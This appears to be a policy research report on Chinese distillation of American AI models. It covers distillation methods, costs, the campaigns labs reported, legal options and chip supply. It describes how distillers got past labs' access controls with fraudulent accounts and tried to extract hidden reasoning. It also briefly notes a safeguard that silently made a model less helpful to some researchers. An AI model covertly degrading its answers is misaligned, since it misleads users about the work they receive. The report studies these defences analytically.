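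The teacher can provide such corrections by grading. The student attempts a task several times, the teacher scores the attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (Luo, Mao et al., 2026) compares several ways to turn a text-only teacher into a source of rewards. One method scores each attempt against a rubric based on the differences between the teacher's work and the student's. Another rewards the student when its next action means the same as the teacher's. A third trains a separate model to distinguish the teacher's work from the student's, and rewards the student for work that this model classifies as the teacher's.

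Their own method lets the student ask the teacher for advice in the middle of a task. When an advised attempt succeeds, the student tries the same task again without help. The training program calculates how likely the student is to write each token of this second attempt, with and without the advised attempt in view. It trains the student to favor the tokens that the advised attempt makes more likely. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, much as in the original form of distillation, although the teacher never reveals its probabilities.

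Across five kinds of long task, this raised a 4-billion-parameter student's average score from 45.3 to 59.8. The teacher, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 80.7. A student trained by reinforcement learning on the same kinds of task, without a teacher, reached 54.2, so the teacher was responsible for 5.6 of the 14.5 points gained. The five rival methods that used a text-only teacher all scored below 54.2.

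Where a program can check whether an answer is right, as in much of maths and coding, distillation may mainly save time rather than add ability. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 students did equally well whether or not they had first learned from a teacher, though distillation could still help a small Llama model.

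### Style, skill and knowledge

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported near parity with the original, but the copies were much weaker than they looked. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested copies with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, trained on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly conversations that users had posted online. The copies learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and paid raters judged about 70 per cent of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the answers were often wrong, and on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem-solving the copies did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse.

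Starting from a larger model helped, but adding more conversations barely did. A narrower experiment worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers about the kind of facts found in Wikipedia, and a student model trained on them quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that type of question.

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University got better results from distilling reasoning than the earlier groups had from distilling chat. In *O1 Replication Journey*, they set out to copy OpenAI's o1 models, the company's first to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid the full reasoning, so the researchers prompted the model to expand on the summary it displayed.

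In their maths experiment, they fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B on tens of thousands of samples. It then solved 13 of 30 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, while o1-preview solved 12. That one-problem lead could easily be luck, and *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the teacher was actually o1-mini, which solved 21.

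A separate experiment tested whether the reasoning helped outside maths. The team selected about 5,000 answers, translated them into Chinese with another OpenAI model, and fine-tuned the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 10,750 examples in the two languages. Three experts then scored its answers to 100 open-ended questions, many of them about long-term planning. Its average scores on the two halves of the test rose from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2. Its score fell slightly on two tests of factual knowledge, and from 69.1 to 62.7 per cent on a third. Huang and colleagues traced much of the problem to the longer reasoning, which included fake web searches with made-up results.

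Both studies suggest that a student model can learn a way of working from fairly few examples. But each fact has to appear somewhere in the training material, and a few thousand maths answers contain very few facts.

### How much data, and where students stop improving

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a large public project, built sets of reasoning data to train models with 7 billion parameters. Results on the 2025 AIME kept improving across successive versions as the sets grew past a million examples.

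| Training set | Examples | Score on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no distillation | None | 8.0% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 12.7% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 25.3% |
| OpenThoughts2 | About 1 million | 38.7% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 53.3% |

The final set was only about a fifth larger than the one before, so most of the last gain came from better choices about how to build it. Guha and colleagues had run more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find those choices. Taking questions from one or two good sources worked better than mixing many, and the open model QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 did better on the tests. Even the final model scored no higher than its starting point on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist academic knowledge.

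More data does not always help. Lù and Reddy saw diminishing returns from additional web tasks, and a weaker teacher that supplied about 40 per cent more steps produced a worse student.

How closely a student matches its teacher also depends on the skill. The last column below shows how much of the original gap between them the training closed.

| Skill | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Gap closed |
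|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI programs run faster (*PassNet* (2026)) | 0.139 | 0.371 | 0.410 | 86% |
| Web tasks on familiar sites (Lù and Reddy) | 31.0% | 41.5% | 51.2% | 52% |
| Simple tasks in unfamiliar office software (Lù and Reddy) | 33.3% | 51.5% | 79.7% | 39% |
| Harder tasks in the same software (Lù and Reddy) | 2.2% | 9.7% | 41.6% | 19% |
| Long coding tasks (Luo and colleagues) | 27.3% | 36.7% | 78.1% | 19% |

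*PassNet* used only 3,899 recorded attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the 0.410 it reports is for frontier models in general. The student came close to matching them on that one narrow task, but students stayed far behind on long or unfamiliar work.

The student's size explains part of this. According to *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a student below a certain size reaches a limit that more training can't overcome, because its internal layers are too narrow to hold everything the teacher represents. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a better teacher can eventually make a small student worse, because the teacher becomes too difficult to imitate. More training can change which teacher works best, according to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), so the gap depends on how much the student is trained as well as on its size.

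Larger students may gain less from distillation. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), distillation raised the score of a student with 0.6 billion parameters by 4.3 points on olympiad maths problems. A student with 4 billion parameters gained nothing, although it started at only 48 per cent and had plenty of room to improve. One with 8 billion parameters lost a point.

All the students in the table have 30 billion parameters or fewer, while the largest Chinese models have a trillion or more. A Chinese company is therefore unlikely to be limited by the size of its student. It may well find that general imitation adds little to an already strong model, and gain more by copying particular skills in which the American model is clearly ahead.

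### What Chinese documents show

Chinese organisations appear to select particular skills to copy. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its report, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes distillation spreading from academic experiments to mainstream industry. Chinese companies have developed software to collect answers automatically, and specialist workers prepare the material for training.

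The Shanghai study was one of the documents. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then scored and refined it and trained small Qwen models on it. In a third, from February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for dividing programming work among several AI agents, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

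A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because it got repeated use out of one expensive query. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to bring cheap AI into manufacturing, but they contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

The review is good evidence that the practice is common, but much weaker evidence of how far it has advanced China's best models. The published examples mostly involve small student models, and GPT-4o was nearly two years old by February 2026. A company that had distilled a current American model in breach of its terms would have little reason to publish the details.

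An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, accepts that there is strong evidence of Chinese distillation but thinks it is unlikely to be even the primary factor (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

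Comparing the two countries' models cannot settle this. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, shows the gap on one index of AI capabilities falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widening to 9 by November 2025. SCSP cautions that these figures cannot separate distillation from China's own progress. The distillation experiments fit Toner's view better than Washington's, since even the more successful student models usually closed only part of the gap with their teachers.

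### The cost of 28.8 million answers

Suppose a company buys 28.8 million answers. According to SCSP, that is the most Anthropic has attributed to operators linked to a single Chinese company. The other figures here are assumptions. The lab charges $5 per million tokens sent to the model and $25 per million tokens the model writes. The total cost then depends on the kind of answer.

| Kind of exchange | Tokens sent | Tokens written | Cost of each | Cost of 28.8 million |
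|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short solution | 1,000 | 1,000 | $0.03 | $0.9 million |
| One step of a long computer task | 30,000 | 2,000 | $0.20 | $5.8 million |
| Long reasoning | 1,000 | 10,000 | $0.255 | $7.3 million |

The lengths are realistic for maths. In the Shanghai study, o1-mini wrote an average of 944 tokens on ordinary competition problems and 9,903 on the harder AIME problems. A set of 1.2 million long answers, the size of OpenThoughts3, would cost only about $306,000.

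Training on the answers is cheaper still. The long-reasoning set contains about 317 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, so a student that uses 30 billion parameters at a time would need about 5.7 × 10²² operations for one pass. A chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 40,000 hours, which would cost about $80,000 at $2 an hour. Training a student ten times larger would cost under $1 million.

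Toner puts the cost of training a leading model at "tens or hundreds of millions of dollars". Even the most expensive set of answers costs about 7 per cent of a $100 million training budget.

But the company must already have a student model worth training, so $7 million alone does not buy a $100 million model. It is fairer to compare the price of the answers with the cost of the human work they replace. If human experts charged $50 for each worked solution, 1.2 million solutions would cost $60 million, about 200 times the price of the model's. Distillation is easily cheap enough to count as a Soviet-style response, but it is less certain whether it can copy enough of a model.

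### What the answers leave out

Toner told the Senate that distillation cannot be used to steal a whole model, though it can let a developer speed up or skip some phases of training. The student model must already have learned language, facts and basic skills from trillions of words. Gudibande and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect imitation data to make up for a weak base model when there was about a thousand times less of it than pretraining data. The need for a strong base model is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023, because anyone can now download one, and many of those available are Chinese.

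The need for computing power is harder to avoid. Fine-tuning takes relatively little, but a company also needs chips to build its own base model, run reinforcement learning and serve customers. A student model as large as its teacher takes about as much computing power to run, so a company with few chips may prefer a smaller one and accept its limits.

The teacher's answers also reveal nothing directly about a model that the lab keeps for its own researchers, or about skills that nobody asked it to show. Two models with the same headline score may therefore differ a great deal in other abilities. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) calls distillation a "lossy projection" of the teacher's behaviour and criticises most studies for never checking which abilities were lost. Hinton's student could recognise a 3 without ever having seen one because it had the teacher's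 probabilities, which a paying customer does not get.

Huang and colleagues' further claim that a student can never surpass its teacher is probably too strong. Reinforcement learning can improve a student beyond what it learned by imitation, and a company can train a student on several teachers at once. In a speech-recognition experiment, Hinton and colleagues trained ten similar networks and distilled their averaged predictions into one. The distilled network classified 60.8 per cent of the sound samples correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for a single network trained in the ordinary way. A Chinese company that collects answers from three American labs might likewise outperform any one of them on some tasks, though it would have to collect new answers whenever a lab released a better model.

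## Have distillation campaigns survived the American crackdown?

Chinese companies were still distilling American models on a growing scale in the summer of 2026, after months of account bans and public accusations. The defences American labs added that autumn seem to have hurt the Chinese companies more. Most of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic, whose Claude models were a main target, and from an unnamed person who spoke to Reuters about one delayed Chinese model.

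### What the American companies reported

According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), Microsoft security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's paid service in 2024. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

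Three American companies disclosed more in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers automatically and had got around its access restrictions. Google's threat-intelligence group reported similar attempts against its Gemini models and said such attempts had increased over the previous year.

Anthropic gave the most detailed account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so they could not have signed up under their own names.

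| Company | Exchanges | Skills it sought | Anthropic's grounds for blaming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics | Request data led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision | Request data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools in long tasks | Request data, shared infrastructure and timing that fitted its product plans |

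When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, but thousands of unrelated customers probably would not switch together. However, outsiders cannot inspect the request data, and SCSP describes the counts as the provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

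The disclosures did not stop the campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), the accused now included Alibaba, Zhipu and Xiaomi as well as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, reports that Anthropic had seen almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. Anthropic attributed 151 million of them, made between May and July, to Alibaba.

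Anthropic's earlier figure for Alibaba-linked operators was 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The new figure is 151 million, or about 1.6 million a day. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, because a company that learns to recognise a campaign will find more of it in old records. But there is no sign in these figures that bans and publicity had discouraged anyone. The larger campaign would not have been expensive either. At the prices assumed earlier for 28.8 million answers, 151 million would cost between about $5 million and $39 million, depending on their length.

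### Checking the September advisory against the calendar

In a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies went further than the labs by calling distillation the core of these companies' AI development. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation, which is a much weaker claim than saying it ordered it. Nothing in the advisory resembles the Soviet system, in which ministries requested particular documents and the KGB went to find them.

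The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core. This inference is weak, because the number of exchanges is a better measure of how hard a company tried than of how much it gained. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj 2026) points out that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet makes some of China's most powerful models. If each of the 150,000 answers DeepSeek got from Claude were 10,000 tokens long, they would total 1.5 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what DeepSeek used to train V3. These volumes don't settle how much distillation helped, because a small set of good reasoning examples can still improve a model a great deal, and DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI.

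The advisory's lists of models are also hard to reconcile with release dates. The agencies name twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3.

| Date | Model released |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o |
| December 2024 | **DeepSeek V3, first version** |
| January 2025 | **DeepSeek R1, first version** |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
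| July 2025 | Grok 4 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

At least eight of the twelve models listed came out after R1, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek kept updating both under the same names. That could explain how GPT-5 helped with V3, which DeepSeek was still revising in December 2025, but not how it helped with R1, which DeepSeek last updated in May. The list also omits OpenAI's o1, the model R1 most resembled. It therefore does little to explain the original R1, which alarmed Washington in January 2025. The only plausible teachers listed for that version are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller related model.

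The agencies' account has similar problems elsewhere. It includes Gemini 3 Pro among the models that MiniMax used to improve M2, although M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. Again, the agencies may mean a later update to M2. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI gives away.

The claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model has better support. Anthropic's report two days later mentions one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, the company's most capable class. The dates are a good reason to distrust the advisory on how much distillation contributed to any particular Chinese model, but they do not undermine the evidence that the campaigns took place, which three companies had reported months before.

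### China's reply

On 9 September, China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and accused Washington of trying to monopolise computing power. It said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies on this pretext. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, added that the advisory offered no evidence.

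The accusation of a double standard has some substance. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. The ministry had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models. Distilling Chinese models is often lawful, since several Chinese developers give theirs away, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits distillation. OpenAI's terms, however, restrict it. Just Security concedes that a serious case against distillation must answer the charge of hypocrisy, because American labs trained their own models on data scraped from the internet.

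But the ministry did not address the fraudulent accounts in its reply. The American agencies had called distillation legitimate and useful, but complained that Chinese companies used disguised access to get answers that American labs had refused to sell them.

The two governments had already discussed this privately. In July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu that collecting American models' answers could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. According to the Reuters account carried by AsiaOne, the Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice. They said they were open to acting against conduct that did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitments. Their response was described by an American official, and China's internet regulator did not respond to a request for comment.

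That answer left Beijing room to act later without conceding anything. It also made a great deal depend on whether distillation counts as theft.

### What American law forbids

No American law bans distillation as such, and Sokhansanj finds that the existing ones fit it badly. Copyright does not help a lab much, because distillation does not copy its software and an AI system cannot be the author of an answer. Patent law is also a poor fit. Trade-secret law protects only information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers.

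The distillers' behaviour is easier to challenge in court than their use of the answers. They usually break the lab's terms of service, which is a breach of contract but rarely a crime. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a user who only breaks such terms has generally not committed computer fraud. Someone who returns under a false identity after the lab has cut off access might have committed it. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public website to obtain protected records.

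The case for treating distillation as trade-secret theft has probably become stronger since Sokhansanj wrote in July. He accepted that the law might apply differently if distillers obtained reasoning that a lab kept private, but saw no evidence that they had. In September Anthropic reported that some campaigns had obtained such reasoning. A lab that hides its model's reasoning is also taking the kind of precaution that the law requires. No court has yet ruled on this, and a judgment against a company in China would be hard to enforce.

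Just Security therefore recommends sanctions. It would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, which restricts the sale of American technology to listed foreign organisations, and would freeze their assets only if the distillation continued. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese company on the list for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Congress was considering narrower measures, including a ban on the Defense Department using models from at least ten Chinese companies or other models substantially derived from them.

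Z.AI's record suggests that the Entity List would do little to stop distillation. The Commerce Department added the company in January 2025 for helping China's military modernise. By mid-2026, according to the three agencies, Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A listing makes it harder to buy chips, but it does not stop a customer whose identity the seller does not know. In the spring, Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, had also doubted that the White House's plans would frighten Chinese labs.

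### The labs' defences

Anthropic's first defences relied on detection and stricter checks on new accounts. A distiller's requests look ordinary individually, but they can be recognised when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on the same request. Distillers replaced banned accounts within hours, however, and Just Security dismissed this sort of defence as triage.

Labs can spot a campaign sooner if they compare what they have seen. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. In April, according to ASIS International, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government would share information about distillation with American companies and help them coordinate. Competitors that exchange data about customers may violate competition law, so Sokhansanj wants an explicit exemption.

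The changes Anthropic announced on 12 October were aimed at the most valuable material, the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes an experiment in which a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8 per cent, so hiding the full version lowered the score by 8.6 percentage points. The two scores do not show how much the summaries still help, because that depends on how well the student did before any distillation.

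Anthropic already showed customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. In the autumn it limited what new customers could change in the record of a conversation and stopped its older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. It added a two-stage filter that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and tightened usage limits for accounts that keep trying. Since 24 September it has also charged for requests the filter blocks. It has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

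The defences also inconvenience honest customers. Anthropic warns developers that some programs that rewrite earlier parts of a conversation may need adjustment. The filter also blocks some innocent requests, though Anthropic puts the rate below 0.1 per cent. When distillers are rare, even a rate that low can make innocent requests a large share of those blocked. If one request in a thousand came from a distiller, and the filter caught 95 per cent of those and wrongly blocked 0.1 per cent of the rest, then out of a million requests it would correctly block 950 and wrongly block 999. Just over half of the blocked requests would be innocent, and their senders would still pay for them.

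The agencies also recommend that labs subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers without knowing it, which is arguably more harmful than a refusal.

Anthropic had already tried something close to this and regretted it. When it launched Claude Fable 5, it passed suspected distillation requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and told the user, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. But a separate safeguard made the model less helpful to people developing frontier models without telling them. After an outcry in June, Anthropic apologised and agreed to make that safeguard visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Willison quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible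 safeguard, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and ready sooner. Labs that follow the agencies' advice will face the same trade-off.

### Has distillation become expensive?

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that its new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as measuring this in reasoning tokens.

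If a distiller now gets a tenth or a hundredth as many useful tokens for the same money, the 1.2 million long answers priced earlier at about $306,000 would cost $3 million or $31 million. Human experts would charge about $60 million for the same number, at the $50 each assumed earlier. Distillation would still be cheaper, even at the top of Anthropic's range. But this assumes that a distiller can make up the loss by sending more requests. It might run out of accounts first, or take so long that the lab replaces the model.

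A distiller may not need to make up the whole loss. If the same percentage cut applied to Alibaba's campaign of 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain. That is plenty for some purposes, since one of the narrow skills discussed earlier took fewer than 4,000 recorded attempts to copy. Long computer tasks need far more exchanges, because one attempt can take dozens.

Anthropic's percentage also covers only the distillation it detects. Suppose distillers were collecting 100 units of data, of which the company detected 80. New defences then cut the detected amount to 4, but some distillers moved to better-hidden accounts, and the undetected amount rose from 20 to 30. Anthropic would report a fall of 95 per cent, while the true fall would be 66 per cent. That would still be a large fall, and the company has not claimed certainty.

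The other way to adapt is to copy another developer's model, which is the weaker-target problem again. Anthropic controls only its own models, and it warned in October that distillers could switch to less protected ones unless other developers and platforms built similar defences. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which shows how quickly a distiller can redirect its requests.

Anthropic appears able to bear the cost of blocking distillers, since most of what it says it has lost is money they would have paid. It calls this revenue meaningful and says it refused trillions of tokens' worth of traffic. At the prices assumed earlier, each trillion tokens would bring in between $5 million and $25 million, far less than the company spends on training. That revenue could still tempt a smaller provider to keep selling to distillers.

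Unlike the Soviet countermeasures, distillation depends on a product that the other side can change in a few weeks, but the distillers can respond just as fast.

### The delay to GLM-5.5

Kratsios argued in April that models built on distillation might not hold up as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The first reported sign of this came on 26 November, in a Reuters story that The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One of them said this was partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective.

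Z.AI plausibly depended on answers from American models. Anthropic says that the company tried to distil Claude while developing an earlier model, GLM-5.3 (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*). But the delay that Reuters links to the safeguards was a matter of weeks, since Z.AI had still hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year. The same person attributed a possible further delay, into the first quarter of 2027 or later, to new American limits on computing power. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Z.AI was then selling, and a project of that size can easily run late for ordinary reasons.

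Meanwhile, on 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it developed from an existing 750-billion-parameter model. According to the company, changes to the design make it as good as models three or four times larger. If so, better engineering has partly made up for the missing data and chips. But the article does not establish that Z.AI developed GLM-5.4 because of the safeguards, and the model may also have been trained on answers collected before the safeguards took effect.

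All the sources for this evidence have a stake in it. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports and has argued that distillation strengthens the case for them. It also has reason to advertise that its defences work. But it has admitted to losing revenue and inconveniencing customers, neither of which helps the company. Someone close to Z.AI might find it convenient to blame the Americans for a late model, but would also be admitting that the company relied on copying them.

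The two accounts come from opposite sides but at least agree on the direction of the change, which makes them more persuasive together than either is alone. They show that distillation probably became harder for one Chinese company in the autumn of 2026, but they are far too little evidence to show that it has stopped or that the effect will last. Anthropic's restriction applied only to accounts opened after 31 August, so distillers had had less than three months to find a way round it when Reuters published its story.

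## Can a rival do without American chips and models?

A Chinese company that can neither steal nor distil the best American model can still build its own and run it on Chinese chips. Chinese developers have already replaced American models for most purposes, with a lag of several months and at fairly low cost. Replacing American chips is slower and far more expensive. As a response to American restrictions, replacing the chips is closer to SK-1000, the Soviet programme to develop matching space weapons, than to the countermeasures of 1987.

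### How much computing power Huawei can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, sold as Ascend. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output in units of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| Average power of each chip, in H100s | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total computing power, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

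Huawei therefore makes less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, and at most 6 per cent within Epoch AI's error range. In late 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) had already forecast that this figure would be 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. CFR wanted to keep the American export controls, but it assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026, more than Epoch AI assumed.

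Huawei's chips are weaker mainly because American and allied controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. The best process at SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese lithography machines to close this gap before 2030.

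In 2026, however, memory supply limits Huawei's AI chip production more than SMIC's manufacturing capacity does. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in September 2025 that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and that Huawei's Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of them. Chinese memory makers are only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory, so Huawei has had to find other sources.

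| Ascend model | Memory | Estimated number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | A slower type, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

On these figures, about a third of Huawei's "domestic" chips contain foreign memory. The stockpile of that memory will probably run out this year. If Huawei then used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

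Huawei's chips look more competitive with Nvidia's for running models than for training them. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's best chip sells for $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 for $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two offer about the same memory reading speed per dollar. Memory speed matters a good deal when a model writes an answer, because the chip has to keep rereading the model's weights.

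Nobody has published a reliable figure for what the Chinese state spends on AI chips alone, but the national chip investment fund gives some idea of the scale. China set up the fund's third phase in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $47.5 billion, and the three phases together come to roughly 687 billion yuan. The fund invests in the whole chip industry, including chips for phones and cars, and the total leaves out local subsidies and cheap loans. But even a tenth of the third phase would be $4.75 billion, an expensive counter at more than a hundred times the highest estimate given earlier for Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude.

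Some of this money would have been spent anyway. TechInsights' *Huawei's Datacenter Chip Roadmap* (2026) links Huawei's revival to a national plan for self-reliance and to state-backed partnerships. China also has ordinary commercial reasons to want its own chips, since it makes much of the world's electronics.

### The software and the networks

A training run needs thousands of chips working together, and the software that coordinates them is one of Nvidia's greatest strengths. Leading labs have used its system, CUDA, for years, and their engineers keep finding faults for Nvidia to fix. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but according to Epoch AI it could not complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia.

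Huawei's CANN software could improve faster than its hardware. Chinese labs that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to make Huawei's Ascend chips work, and the faults they report help Huawei improve CANN. They may also tell Huawei more about their models than American labs tell Nvidia, since many publish their designs. Epoch AI thinks this process has barely started and that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

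Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its current large system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and it planned one with 8,192 for the end of 2026. In a system that size, data may have to cross several shared links to reach a distant chip, so performance depends heavily on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips. Huawei has not published measurements showing how well this works.

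Chinese customers are buying whatever chips are available. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200.

### How many months behind are Chinese models?

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes two ways to measure a gap in months. The usual measure is how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. The other is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the leader scores 100 and gains 2 points a month, while the follower scores 86 and gains 1. The follower is 7 months behind on the first measure and 14 on the second. All the estimates below use the first, which makes a follower that is improving more slowly than the leader look closer than it is.

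The American government's testing centre, CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. *On Kimi K3* gives the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's personal judgement of the model Moonshot released in July. Epoch AI has the longest record, based on an index that combines many tests.

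| Estimate | Chinese models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | The best at each date | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
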